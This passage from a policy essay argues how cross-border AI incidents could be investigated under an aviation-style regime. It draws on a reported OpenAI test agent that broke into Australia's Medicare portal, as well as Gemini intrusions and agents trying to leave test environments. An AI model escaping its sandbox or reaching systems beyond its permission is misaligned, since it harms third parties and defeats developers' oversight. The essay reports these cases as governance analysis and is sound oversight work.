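| Country of the airline | United States, where OpenAI is based |
| Country of design | United States, where OpenAI developed the model |
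| Country of manufacture | No clear equivalent, though it could be where the model was trained |
| Country of registration | None, because no country keeps an international register of models |

The American representative might come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. They and the Australian investigators would find out what instructions the agent had received, which tools it had, whether any alarm went off and why nobody at OpenAI noticed for weeks. They would publish their findings, and other developers could check their own tests for the same faults.

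It is better for the country that suffered the harm to lead the investigation, because the owner of a damaged system has the least interest in hiding how the damage happened, though Australia might also want to play down the weakness in its own portal. One could object that the accident happened in the United States, where the agent was presumably running, and that only its effects reached Australia. But by that reasoning the developer's country would lead nearly every investigation, including those in which it had the most reason to protect a company.

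The location of the evidence is a more serious problem. A plane that crashes in Ethiopia leaves its wreckage and usually its recorders there. In the Medicare case, Australia had only a server's records of what the agent had requested, while OpenAI had the agent's instructions and the record of its steps. Annex 13 requires countries to give investigators any relevant information they have, but the American government could not pass on files it had never received. An AI version of Annex 13 would have to require the developer's country to obtain such files, by court order if necessary.

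Investigators could not easily replace missing records by repeating the test, because AI systems behave inconsistently. Workshop participants noted this inconsistency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If an agent misbehaved in one run out of 200, investigators would need 460 runs for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They would also need the exact version of the model, which the company might have deleted.

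Annex 13 also assumes that each accident happens in one place. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents. Suppose these organisations were spread over 25 countries and each country began its own investigation. OpenAI's engineers would have to explain the same test system separately to 25 governments, all competing for their attention. Annex 13 lets a country hand over its investigation to another, as Ukraine did in 2014. Ukraine clearly had the right to do that, but it may be unclear which of the 25 countries would.

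### Telling the other country

No country can lead an investigation of an incident it does not know about. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by about 26 days, to 15 August. To speed up discovery, governments would have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests. OpenAI is now spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old runs, which suggests that catching an incident while it is happening is much cheaper.

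Delays like this are common. The security company Manifold compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents, and the median time from the start of an incident to its disclosure was 70 days (IT Brew, *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*). This figure is only a rough guide, because Manifold sells protection against such incidents and its list leaves out those that were never disclosed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during another laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper had asked about it.

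Most existing laws would not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met these states' definitions of a critical incident. California officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission says in non-binding guidance that the definition also includes cybersecurity breaches.

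GovAI, a research organisation, recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training and internal tests. Aviation's Annex 13 similarly covers both accidents and serious incidents in which an accident nearly happened. An AI near miss is harder to define. If every blocked attempt by an agent to leave its test environment counted, regulators could receive thousands of reports a week and overlook the important ones. A workable rule might require companies to report promptly whenever an agent reaches someone else's system, and to submit a monthly summary of failed attempts.

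Albanese said that Australia would require companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. HeadTopics reports that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report promptly, and GovAI proposes testing similar protection. This is sensible as long as the protection covers the incident and not a company's failure to fix the cause afterwards. Otherwise, the cheapest option for a company would be to report the incident and leave the cause unfixed.

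A national reporting rule may still leave foreign victims uninformed. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It assigned a senior defence official to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Under such a process, American officials could know about a break-in at an Australian agency long before Australia did, unless they also had to tell Australia.

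That duty has a nuclear precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once, directly or through the IAEA, of a nuclear accident whose radiation could affect them. The convention took effect a month later, so governments can agree on notification quickly when they are worried enough. The duty might be more necessary for AI than for nuclear accidents, because Services Australia had no instrument that could have detected OpenAI's agent as Sweden detected the radiation.

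### What an international body could add

An international AI body could choose which country leads the investigation when Annex 13's rule does not settle it. If only one country had suffered harm, it would lead. If several had, the body could have 48 hours to appoint one of them, considering where the damage was worst and which country had the staff. The developer's country and the country that housed the data centre would send representatives. A country could still run its own enforcement investigation, but the developer would explain its test system to only one safety team.

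The body could also keep a list of contacts who answer at any hour. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If companies had to notify one international office as well as the victim, that office would receive a serious warning even if the victim's copy went to the wrong address. The office would alert the governments concerned and record the time, which would help settle later arguments about who knew what and when.

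A common evidence store would be even more useful, but harder to design. It could not hold everything, because OpenAI alone is searching about 50 petabytes of records, which would take more than 15 months to send at 10 gigabits a second. Companies could instead send fingerprints of their logs at the time of each test, then deposit the full records of a particular run after an incident. They would also have to keep the version of the model involved. According to Manifold's figures, only 12 per cent of disclosures identified the exact model and version, and only 24 per cent fully explained the root cause.

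An international investigation may be unable to establish what happened if a government under suspicion holds the evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed 269 people. The Soviet navy secretly recovered the flight recorders. ICAO investigated without them and could offer only possible explanations of why the plane was off course. It got the recordings from Russia in January 1993 and reopened the case. They showed that the autopilot had held a constant compass heading and that the crew had not noticed. Investigators of an AI incident might likewise wait years for a decisive log if a government had a reason to hide it.

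The store would attract attackers, because a detailed record of how an agent broke into a government portal could show them how to do the same. The safest approach would be to leave the records encrypted in the developer's country and give the international body only their fingerprints and part of the key. Investigators would then need the body's agreement to open the records. But the country housing the store could still refuse to let them in or cut off the connection.

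Access rules would have to separate safety from enforcement. If the ICO could read every interview in the store before deciding on a fine, engineers would stop giving candid interviews. But if the ICO had no access, a company could keep embarrassing documents from it by putting them in the store and calling them safety evidence. Annex 13 suggests a middle course, in which police and regulators can get the original logs from the company under their own powers, but need a judge's permission to see what witnesses told the safety investigators.

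### The case for a network of regulators

Most of this may not require a new organisation. *Just Security* argues that the urgent need is for a rapid response network of existing AI institutes, including China's. Members would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements. When one country's regulator identified a widespread harm, the others would have to respond as far as their own laws allowed, and at least to an agreed minimum. Such agreements could take effect within months, while a treaty organisation could take a decade.

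The privacy regulators' record supports this argument. The ICO and its Canadian partner finished the 23andMe investigation in about a year, without an international secretariat. Annex 13 also offers some support, because ICAO writes the rules but national boards do nearly all the investigating. ICAO investigates only in rare cases, such as flight 007. Regulators could define similar roles for AI investigations and follow them voluntarily until governments made them binding.

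In a case like Grok, a network of national regulators would probably work as well as an international body. The images were public, so nobody had to notify anyone, and the regulators mainly lacked a shared set of facts about the company. They could have appointed one regulator to collect those facts. An international body would have faced the same differences in national law, and it could not have fined X unless governments had given it that power, which they are reluctant to give up.

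Break-ins by AI agents are a harder case, because the evidence and the damage are often in different countries. A network works well when its members want to help each other. If the American government decided that an agent's records were too sensitive to share, the other members could complain but would have no right to them. Excluding the United States would also be awkward, since most of the companies are there. A binding agreement with a default leader would at least make the refusal a breach to which other governments could respond.

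The choice of leader also depends on which countries belong to the network. Britain, Canada and Australia trusted one another long before the 23andMe and Clearview investigations. China and the United States have agreed to open a channel for incidents, but neither would readily let the other lead an investigation on its own territory. They might accept Singapore or Switzerland, particularly if an international body appointed the leader under a rule that both had agreed to before any incident.
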